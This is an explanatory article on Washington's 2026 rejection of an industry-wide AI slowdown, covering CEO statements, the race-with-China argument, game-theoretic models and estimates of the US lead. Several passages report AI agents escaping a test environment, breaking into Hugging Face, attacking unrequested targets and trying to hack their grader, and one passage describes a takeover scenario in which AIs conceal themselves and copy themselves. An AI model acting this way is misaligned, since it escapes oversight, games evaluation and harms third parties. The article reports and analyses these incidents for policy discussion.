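# US government opposition to a mandatory, industry-wide slowdown of AI development

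## What an industry-wide slowdown is and how Washington came to reject it

A mandatory industry-wide slowdown of AI development is a legal requirement that all leading AI developers limit how fast they build more capable models. The United States has never had one. In September 2026, the heads of the largest American AI companies said publicly that the industry needed to slow down, and their most detailed proposal depended on the government's help. President Donald Trump and the Speaker of the House of Representatives refused. Both argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and Trump also said the warnings were exaggerated.

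The refusal followed from a policy Trump had set in January 2025, in his first week back in office, that made American dominance in AI a formal aim of the federal government.

### Frontier models, compute and AI takeover

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of American companies build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Training these models and running them for customers takes very large amounts of computing power, or compute, which means chips, data centres and electricity. Because compute is physical and expensive, restricting it is one obvious way to limit the pace of development. A government could also require models to pass tests before release, or restrict how much AI research AI systems may do.

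Frontier models now often work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision, sometimes in large groups. Developers try to make these agents pursue what people want, a problem researchers call alignment, which nobody has fully solved. A failure of alignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but in a strong one it could lead to an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over important systems or over humanity, against people's will.

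Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. AI takeover is one possible route to it, though AI systems could keep control of an important network without endangering the species. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator thezvi quotes a description of the extreme case by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction. In Soares's scenario, AI systems learn to conceal their activity, copy themselves and raise their own intelligence, and end up running automated factories that crowd humanity out. Soares says that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or above 90%, estimates that rest more on judgement than measurement.

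Much of the urgency in 2026 comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable successors. If each generation of models shortens the time needed to build the next, developers have less time to test each one, just as the models become harder to test.

### One company, several companies, or the law

A company can slow down on its own. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Competition keeps companies from going further, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in terms of game theory. Suppose two labs both think a slower pace would be safer. Each would gain customers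 by continuing if the other slowed, and lose customers by slowing if the other continued. Both therefore continue, although both would have preferred to slow down together.

Companies can try to escape the dilemma by agreeing to slow down together. This removes the competitive disadvantage of going slowly as long as everybody complies, but nobody can enforce a purely voluntary agreement. It may also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among rivals to hold back better products could look like one, whatever its purpose. This is why the companies are interested in an antitrust waiver, which is government permission to coordinate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid.

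A law mandating a slowdown can bind every developer above some threshold, including those that would never have signed a voluntary agreement, and companies that obey it are not colluding. But the government has to define what it is limiting, find a way to check compliance, and accept that the law does not bind laboratories in China.

A moratorium goes further than any of these because it completely halts some kind of AI development, either for a set time or until a condition is met. The best-known proposal is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Under a slowdown, by contrast, companies keep training new models. People who called for a slowdown in 2026 mostly spoke of "pacing", partly to distinguish their proposal from the 2023 one.

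### The employees' letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by employees of frontier AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026. The signers wrote that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research. They said it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but there is a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may then need more time, they wrote, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

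As thezvi stresses, the signers asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, and people could sign even if they thought a slowdown premature or doubted that one would ever be necessary. OpenAI endorsed the statement on that basis, saying that frontier development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Anthropic also supported it and pointed to its own research on recursive self-improvement. Signers held quite different views. Vie McCoy of OpenAI opposed stopping AI development and hoped for a future with many superintelligent systems, while Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wanted the groundwork ready in case the world urgently needed a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

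Many news reports gave the number of signers as 1,134, the count on the day of publication. A copy of the public list made that evening (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By early August, the software developer Simon Willison was reporting a total of 1,324.

The letter is good evidence that senior people at competing laboratories take a loss of control seriously, but poor evidence of what the average employee thinks. Its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Anthropic's chief executive with several of his co-founders. However, they are a small and self-selected minority. Andrew Trask compared a slightly later count with staff numbers from LinkedIn, in figures that thezvi reproduces, and found that about 10% of Anthropic's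 employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Nearly half of the signatories come from one company, and hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed. The signatories also include recruiters and sales staff.

It is even weaker evidence on existential risk, a term the signers avoided. Soares objected that some readers can take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while others can take it to mean the end of humanity. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures.

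### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for the slowdown itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he had changed his mind over the preceding few months and gave two reasons.

One was recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The other was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. By his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the agents also tried to hack into the "grader", the program scoring them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm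 that was similarly misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. He also reported milder incidents at other companies, including his own.

Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control) and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, calls this the essay's testable claim because it gives a mechanism, a date and a sum. The claim is only partly testable, because Amodei wrote about what a swarm could be capable of if it were also badly misaligned, so the absence of such an attack in 2027 would not refute him. He supported the dates by pointing to the accelerating rate of progress, but gave no calculation.

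He wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. It does not require halting training or technical progress. He thought the pause proposals of 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He considered current models well worth studying, and thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

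The plan has three parts, and they need very different amounts of government.

"Embedded evaluators" are teams of outsiders, one at each frontier company, with ongoing access much like an employee's. They check the company's safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting such a team, which it could do without anyone's permission, and Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

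"Democratic coordination", the industry-wide slowdown proper, means common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress among companies in democratic countries. Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. In Parekh's summary, the approach combines regulation of every American frontier laboratory, so that none loses ground by slowing, with voluntary standards, government mediation and an antitrust waiver. Amodei preferred a series of capability checkpoints. A model that can defeat common forms of sandboxing, the software walls that confine a program during testing, would need certified alignment properties before its developer could release it. He thought companies could game a cap on training compute or on the use of AI inside the laboratory more easily than they could game checkpoints.

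Only governments can pursue "global coordination", because it means negotiating with authoritarian states, above all China. According to Parekh's summary, Amodei ranked four possible agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on using AI for biological weapons was feasible, but that a global body for testing models before release would be hard to give any real power. He thought a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modeled on the American-Soviet arms treaties of the 1970s, was barely possible, and a full pause was unlikely soon. He also accepted that the democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and wanted to protect that lead by keeping advanced chips from China.

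Two months later, Amodei (2026) made the legal side more explicit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He again called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What the other chief executives endorsed

The four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, but they did not all endorse the same thing.

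Sam Altman of OpenAI went furthest, writing in a post, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and promised that OpenAI would have them too. The post does not mention a law, but days earlier OpenAI had published a long text in favour of mandatory national safety requirements (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI*). Such requirements might slow a company that cannot meet them, but they do not in themselves limit the pace of development.

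Musk's support was more general. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he posted his agreement with Amodei's concerns, but mentions no commitment by xAI. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported Amodei's call, but mentions no specific pledge. Neither account shows Musk or Hassabis asking for a legally required slowdown.

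Of these figures, Microsoft's Satya Nadella has the least clear position. The Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* reports that he supports deliberate pacing, stronger safeguards, wider access to AI and governance by more than a few companies. But when podcast hosts asked him on 15 September whether frontier development needed to slow down, he replied that the most important thing was to spread the technology widely and maintain competition. *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026) reports that he compared agents that hack their way through a task to a database bug that destroys data, which a developer would stop at once to repair. He favoured continuous monitoring and independent testing. This amounts to support for companies stopping to fix their own faults, which is much less than a common limit on all companies.

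Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, whose company designs most of the chips that frontier models run on, disagreed and dismissed the risks as overblown.

### Federal policy from 2023 to 2026

No president has tried to limit the pace of AI development by law. The nearest thing to general federal oversight was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and to share their safety test results. Developers that reported could continue their work. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

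Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It committed the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend or undo whatever stood in the way of that aim. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan.

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, has three pillars. The innovation pillar is about removing regulation, encouraging open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and getting businesses and agencies to use AI. The infrastructure pillar covers data centres, chip factories, electricity and the workers to build them. The pillar on international diplomacy and security combines exports of American AI to allies with controls on what China can buy. The plan also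 provides for research into how models work and for testing them for national-security risks, but nothing in it would slow a developer down.

Trump also issued an order in June 2026 that, as Garekar describes it, made government review of companies' new models voluntary. That month, the White House forced two Anthropic models off the market for a couple of weeks over cybersecurity fears. It had to use export-control law because the country had no AI-specific safety law. A general limit on the pace of development would therefore very probably need an act of Congress.

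### Who answered for the government in September

Trump replied on Sunday 13 September, the day after the essay, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. NPR reports that he told reporters "we can put guardrails" on AI, but that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He had already dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026), and on 14 September he called the whole concern a hoax.

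House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on CNN the same Sunday, arguing that China would overtake the United States. He also warned against rushed regulation by Congress and wanted technology companies to take the lead in making AI safer. Johnson cannot speak for the administration, but as Speaker he has great influence over which bills reach a vote, so his opposition is a practical obstacle to any statute.

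The third voice was David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor. NPR called him co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, while Garekar, two days later, called him Trump's former "AI czar". Both descriptions were accurate. In 2025 Sacks was the White House Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, the job the press nicknamed "czar". He signed the Action Plan in that role in July 2025, together with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. By 13 September 2026 Sacks had left that post and was co-chairing the council, which advises the president but cannot make rules. His posts on X that weekend carried weight because he had influenced earlier policy, but they were not government decisions.

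Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. He was addressing companies that want to slow down on their own, but Amodei had complained that competition puts such companies at a serious disadvantage. Johnson objected to a moratorium, which Amodei had ruled out. Trump's argument about China does apply to Amodei's proposal, because a limit on American companies alone would give Chinese companies time to catch up. Amodei had conceded this when he tied the length of any slowdown to the size of the American lead. Trump later met the executives, and on 29 September he signed the September accord with them, a voluntary safety agreement that did not legally require any company to slow down.

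## The argument that the United States must win a race with China

Spelled out in full, Trump and Johnson's case against a slowdown runs as follows:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. China is close enough behind the United States to take the lead.
3. A law that slowed American companies would not slow Chinese ones.
4. A mandatory American slowdown would therefore hand the advantage to China.

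The claim that AI leadership is decisive has been official policy since 2025. According to the Action Plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and benefit economically and militarily. Trump has made the same claim, saying "whoever wins AI wins."

Officials are less consistent about how close China is. Trump stressed the American lead and said, "frankly, I want to keep it that way" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Johnson's warning that China would overtake the United States makes sense only if the lead is short, and most estimates measure it in months.

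An American law would leave Chinese companies free to continue. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical use of this point by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In response, the think tank pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence that autumn with more than $53 billion in investment. It concluded that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

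The argument holds only if the slowdown lasts long enough to use up the American lead, and only if losing the lead is worse than whatever the slowdown would prevent. Amodei's plan limits the slowdown to what the lead allows. Trump dismissed the danger and, according to Superville and Tang, also suggested that winning would help address the risks.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, developed that last idea most fully in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts that he wanted the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it when necessary, for example by putting extra work into alignment just as AI began to improve itself rapidly. Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. On this view,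 a lead is valuable partly because it allows a slowdown at the most dangerous moment. Amodei's plan is similar, except that he thinks it is time to start using the lead. Trump did not say when he would use any of it.

### What counts as winning

A race has a finish line, and people in Washington have described at least three.

One way to win the race is to be first to build superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains the reasoning. Large groups of AGI systems could automate most labour and speed up research, and the resulting economic and technological superiority would lead to military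 superiority. The winner might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as enough superiority to dominate the world completely. A slowdown directly threatens this kind of victory, because a country that comes second may never get another chance. But the winner also has to keep control of what it has built, since no country wins if a superintelligence escapes human control.

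Military superiority is a looser goal and does not require superintelligence. Armed forces can gain a great deal by using existing models in drones, intelligence analysis and planning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought AI advances were unlikely to quickly bring military dominance. In their view, military strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If they are right, slowing frontier AI development would do the American military little harm at first, since it could keep adopting existing models. Cyber operations are probably an exception, because a more capable model can find weaknesses that its predecessor missed.

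In September 2025, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, defined winning the race in commercial terms. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* reports that he wanted most of the world to use American AI chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share," he said. He suggested measuring that share by the number of tokens, or small units of text, that each country's systems process, although nobody has a good way to count Chinese usage.

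A slowdown threatens market share least. American companies could still sell chips, rent out data centres and improve products built on existing models while they developed new models more slowly. If the slowdown went on for years, better Chinese models would attract some of their customers, though customers also care about price and availability. A country that falls behind can recover, because competition for market share has no decisive moment.

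Trump's slogan does not distinguish between these goals, but his administration's policies fit the commercial one best. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay for The Wire China, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the administration as fairly sceptical about AGI and more concerned with the pre-eminence of the American technology stack. The administration has also let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the government is not consistently racing. Krishnan defended chip exports by arguing that they take revenue from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Exporting chips is a reasonable way to compete for customers, but it makes less sense in a race to superintelligence because it gives China computing power.

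The case against a slowdown is weaker for officials who doubt that superintelligence is coming, because only a race for superintelligence could end in irreversible defeat. These officials can still worry about losing sales to China, but for them a year's delay would be an ordinary commercial cost.

### A simple game

Suppose the stakes are as high as the slogan implies. A two-player game shows what else the argument depends on. The numbers are invented for illustration.

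Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. Game theorists call this a "dominant" choice. Both countries therefore race and get 2 points each, instead of the 3 they would get by both slowing down. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that the AI companies face.

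So far the game leaves out any danger from the AI itself. Suppose racing creates a risk of AI takeover, which would harm both countries whoever caused it. Each country's expected loss from a takeover is *D* if both race and half of *D* if only one does. The table lists the American score first.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows down** | 3, 3 | 1 − *D*/2, 4 − *D*/2 |
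| **United States races** | 4 − *D*/2, 1 − *D*/2 | 2 − *D*, 2 − *D* |

If China slows down, the United States gets 3 by slowing down and 4 − *D*/2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 − *D*/2 by slowing down and 2 − *D* by racing. In both cases the two payoffs are equal when *D* is 2, so racing dominates when *D* is below 2 and slowing down dominates when *D* is above 2. Above 2, the United States should slow down even if China does not, because racing would add more danger than advantage.

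*D* is the probability of a takeover multiplied by the number of points each country would lose in one. If that loss is 20 points, *D* reaches 2 when a race between both countries carries a 10% risk of takeover. If the loss is 200 points, a 1% risk is enough. These percentages count only the risk that racing adds to the danger that would exist anyway.

The race argument therefore depends on an unstated estimate of takeover risk. Someone who accepts its claims about China can consistently conclude that the United States should race if they think the risk is close to zero, but can reach the opposite conclusion if they think it is substantial. When Trump calls the danger a hoax, he supplies the low estimate that the argument needs.

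The sharp switch at 2 comes from the assumption that one racer causes half as much danger as two. If a single reckless developer is instead enough to cause the whole loss, then once *D* is above 1, each country prefers to slow down if the other does. But if the other country races, the danger is there anyway, and racing still gives 2 − *D* instead of 1 − *D*. Two outcomes are now stable, one in which both slow down and one in which both race. The obstacle to slowing down is now each country's doubt that the other will do the same, rather than the temptation to race.

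### What the published models add

The first formal model of an AI race was much gloomier. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, there is a disaster.

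A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. If its enmity is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Taken literally, "Whoever wins AI wins" implies an enmity close to 1.

Teams cut safety until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra danger. Suppose capability ranges from 0 to 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The formulas then give a 50% chance of disaster for two fully hostile teams and 80% for five. If two teams are half as hostile, the chance falls to zero. More knowledge can increase the risk. When two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

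These percentages follow from the chosen assumptions and are not estimates of the real probability of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that, at full enmity, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. This assumption favours racing, but human extinction would be worse for Americans than a Chinese lead in AI. Later models drop the assumption, and cooperation becomes much easier to sustain.

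Abraham, Kavner and Moon built such a model at the research organisation RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster, less careful one. Accelerating alone improves a country's chance of being first, but acceleration by either country imposes the same shared cost on both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone is larger than that cost. Suppose being first is worth 10 points and being second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating a reckless one. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, an expected gain of 2 points. If the shared cost is below 2, both countries accelerate. If it is above 2, mutual restraint is stable, but mutual acceleration is stable too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that both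 governments would need to recognise the risk and have some means of checking each other's behaviour.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how likely disaster must be for a mutual pause to be stable. The threshold is 10% if disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, 1% if it would be 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equal in size. How bad it would be to lose to China does not affect these thresholds, because nobody loses the race while both sides pause, but it does affect how much a country risks by trusting the other side. A commenter objected that political leaders might value victory far more than the examples assume, for instance if they hoped that superintelligence would greatly extend their own lives.

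Roussel and colleagues' model allows one country to start ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on expert surveys, and that pausing carries none. In one case, two countries are evenly matched, the winner gets everything, and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. Under their formulas, racing is then the only stable outcome if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is between 1.6 and about 8.9 times as bad, both countries will pause if each trusts the other. Above 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does.

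In the model, a large lead makes the leader more willing to pause, because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard less willing, because cutting corners may be its only chance. The cost needed to bring the laggard into a mutual pause therefore rises towards 4.2. Below that level the leader may pause while the laggard races, which is what Washington fears. Even then, the leader does better by pausing, because racing would increase the danger more than it would reduce the risk of defeat.

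Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly recognise how harmful losing control would be, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence about the United States is weak. They cite Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump had revoked more than a year before they published. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

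These models treat the race as one decision or a series of similar rounds, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. The companies can race or pace themselves so that neither gets ahead of safety research. Of these two outcomes, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, and only pacing is when the risk is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the companies give up less growth. Fudenberg and Koh designed the model for companies but think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

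Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. In Armstrong's model, teams are safer when they know less about each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that can hide its new AI models has time to build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to cheating by racing, and that threat discourages cheating. Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to lower it. Since governments can also change course, Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to a slowdown that lasts for months or years.

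*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that accumulating existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. The newer models' results therefore broadly match those of the simple game, in which racing makes sense when the shared danger is small and restraint becomes possible when it is large.

Real people may be slower to change course than the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. They conclude that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind could lead to unsafe play, rather than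 a taste for risk alone. If governments behave similarly, they could keep racing after the danger had made it irrational. The experiment is only a rough guide to how governments would behave, because each participant bore only their own risk, whereas a takeover would threaten both countries.

### Whether there is a race at all

Some critics deny that a race is under way. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI and that its AI strategy prioritizes long-term development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in July 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight, all of which they considered unlikely in a real race. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms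 race.

This is good evidence that Beijing is not openly running a crash programme to build superintelligence. It is weaker evidence about what Chinese leaders intend, since a government that wanted to surprise its rivals would not announce its plans, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to China's public behaviour. Wu's roadmap shows that at least one large Chinese company aims to build superintelligence. Defenders of the race argument also do not have to claim that China is racing now, only that it would take the lead if the United States gave it the chance.

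Another criticism concerns who promoted the idea. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies spreading the story through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Some had an obvious interest in doing so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI argued against rules on training with copyrighted material by saying they would hurt America's chances against China. They also note that Altman and Amodei had both said democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do. Trump and Johnson have since used much the same argument against Altman and Amodei.

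This history does not refute the argument, since an interested party can still be right. But because of it, repetition by many companies and lobbyists should not count as independent confirmation. Agreement among the critics calls for the same caution, because they are a small and overlapping group. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article. Rendall and colleagues rely on his work, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Dung is an author of three of the papers discussed here.

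The most serious criticism is that talk of a race could start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma much like the one above. They then lower the payoff when both countries race, because haste increases the risks of takeover, misuse and war. They also lower the payoff for racing alone, because a lead may not bring dominance if the rival steals the leading model or sabotages the data centres that run it. After these changes, a country does better by racing only if its rival also races. Each country's choice therefore depends on what it expects of the other, and a government that announces a race gives its rival a reason to join. The payoffs are the authors' own judgements, so the exercise illustrates the argument but does not prove it.

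One reply is that China will pursue the most capable AI for its own commercial and military reasons, regardless of US policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they deny that anyone can be certain of this. Neither side has direct evidence of how China would respond to legal restraints on US frontier developers, because the United States has never imposed any.

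Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as the case for racing assumes, then a race to build it is extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose might attack first, and a system powerful enough to defeat a major state might also be powerful enough to escape its makers' control. They therefore see the race as a problem of trust between the two countries rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Someone could avoid this conclusion by holding that superintelligence will be both overwhelmingly powerful and easy to control, but would have to defend both beliefs.

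Rendall and colleagues raise a related objection to Aschenbrenner's plan. He assumed that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, could then pressure or disarm China without unacceptable consequences, and would use its lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues especially doubt the last assumption, because they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned.

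Other scholars think critics exaggerate the danger of war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND and Perry World House collection by Sarah Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable, possibly because advanced AI could help leaders avoid the misperceptions that cause wars. In the same collection, James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear arsenal. If Fearon is right, China has less reason to attack a country that is pulling ahead in AI. But the United States would also have less to fear from coming second, because its nuclear deterrent would still work.

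## How large the American lead is and what a slowdown would do to it

Whether a slowdown would let China take the lead depends on how large the American lead is, how long the slowdown lasts and how fast Chinese companies advance in the meantime. Officials' estimates of the lead range from three months to "a lot". Most independent estimates fall between three and nine months. The estimates differ partly because people are measuring different things.

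### What officials have said

The most specific official estimate of the American lead came from Sacks in June 2025, when he was still the White House adviser on AI. He told an Amazon conference in Washington that China was "not years and years behind", but perhaps three to six months. According to PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*, the White House later explained that he meant AI models, and that Chinese chips were still years behind American ones.

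A year later his estimate had grown. In a June 2026 interview covered by Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China." He had left the adviser's post by then, so this was not strictly an official estimate. Neither article mentions a measurement behind his numbers.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the United States had a "comfortable" lead in 2020 but that by 2024 the gap had begun to "close significantly", according to The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead*. He did not give a number for the size of the lead.

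Trump has been the most confident about the size of the lead and the least precise. In January 2026 he said the country led "by a lot". A PolitiFact fact-check, *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026), reported that experts put the lead at a few months. In August Trump said the country was "way ahead of number two", though he also said he never wanted to underestimate China (IANS, 2026, *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*). On 29 September, the day of the September accord, he again said "we're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). He gave no number of months in any of these statements.

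Sacks and Trump both opposed regulation that would slow the AI industry, but they disagreed about the size of the American lead. Sacks thought the lead was so short that "every month counts", and warned that the US could lose it under an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Trump thought the lead was long and said rules must not stifle the industry that had built it. But a longer lead would let the US slow down with less risk of China catching up, so if Trump is right about its size, his argument about China is weaker than Sacks's.

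### How researchers measure the lag

The usual way to measure the American lead is to give Chinese and American models the same tests and find how long ago an American model first did as well as the Chinese one does now.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

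The method gives only a rough estimate of how far behind a Chinese model is. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, scored 145 when it came out in November 2025. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, so the Chinese model was almost seven months behind. But the confidence interval around Kimi K2 Thinking's score is about four points wide. That equals about three and a half months of progress for the best American models, which have gained 14 points a year since September 2024.

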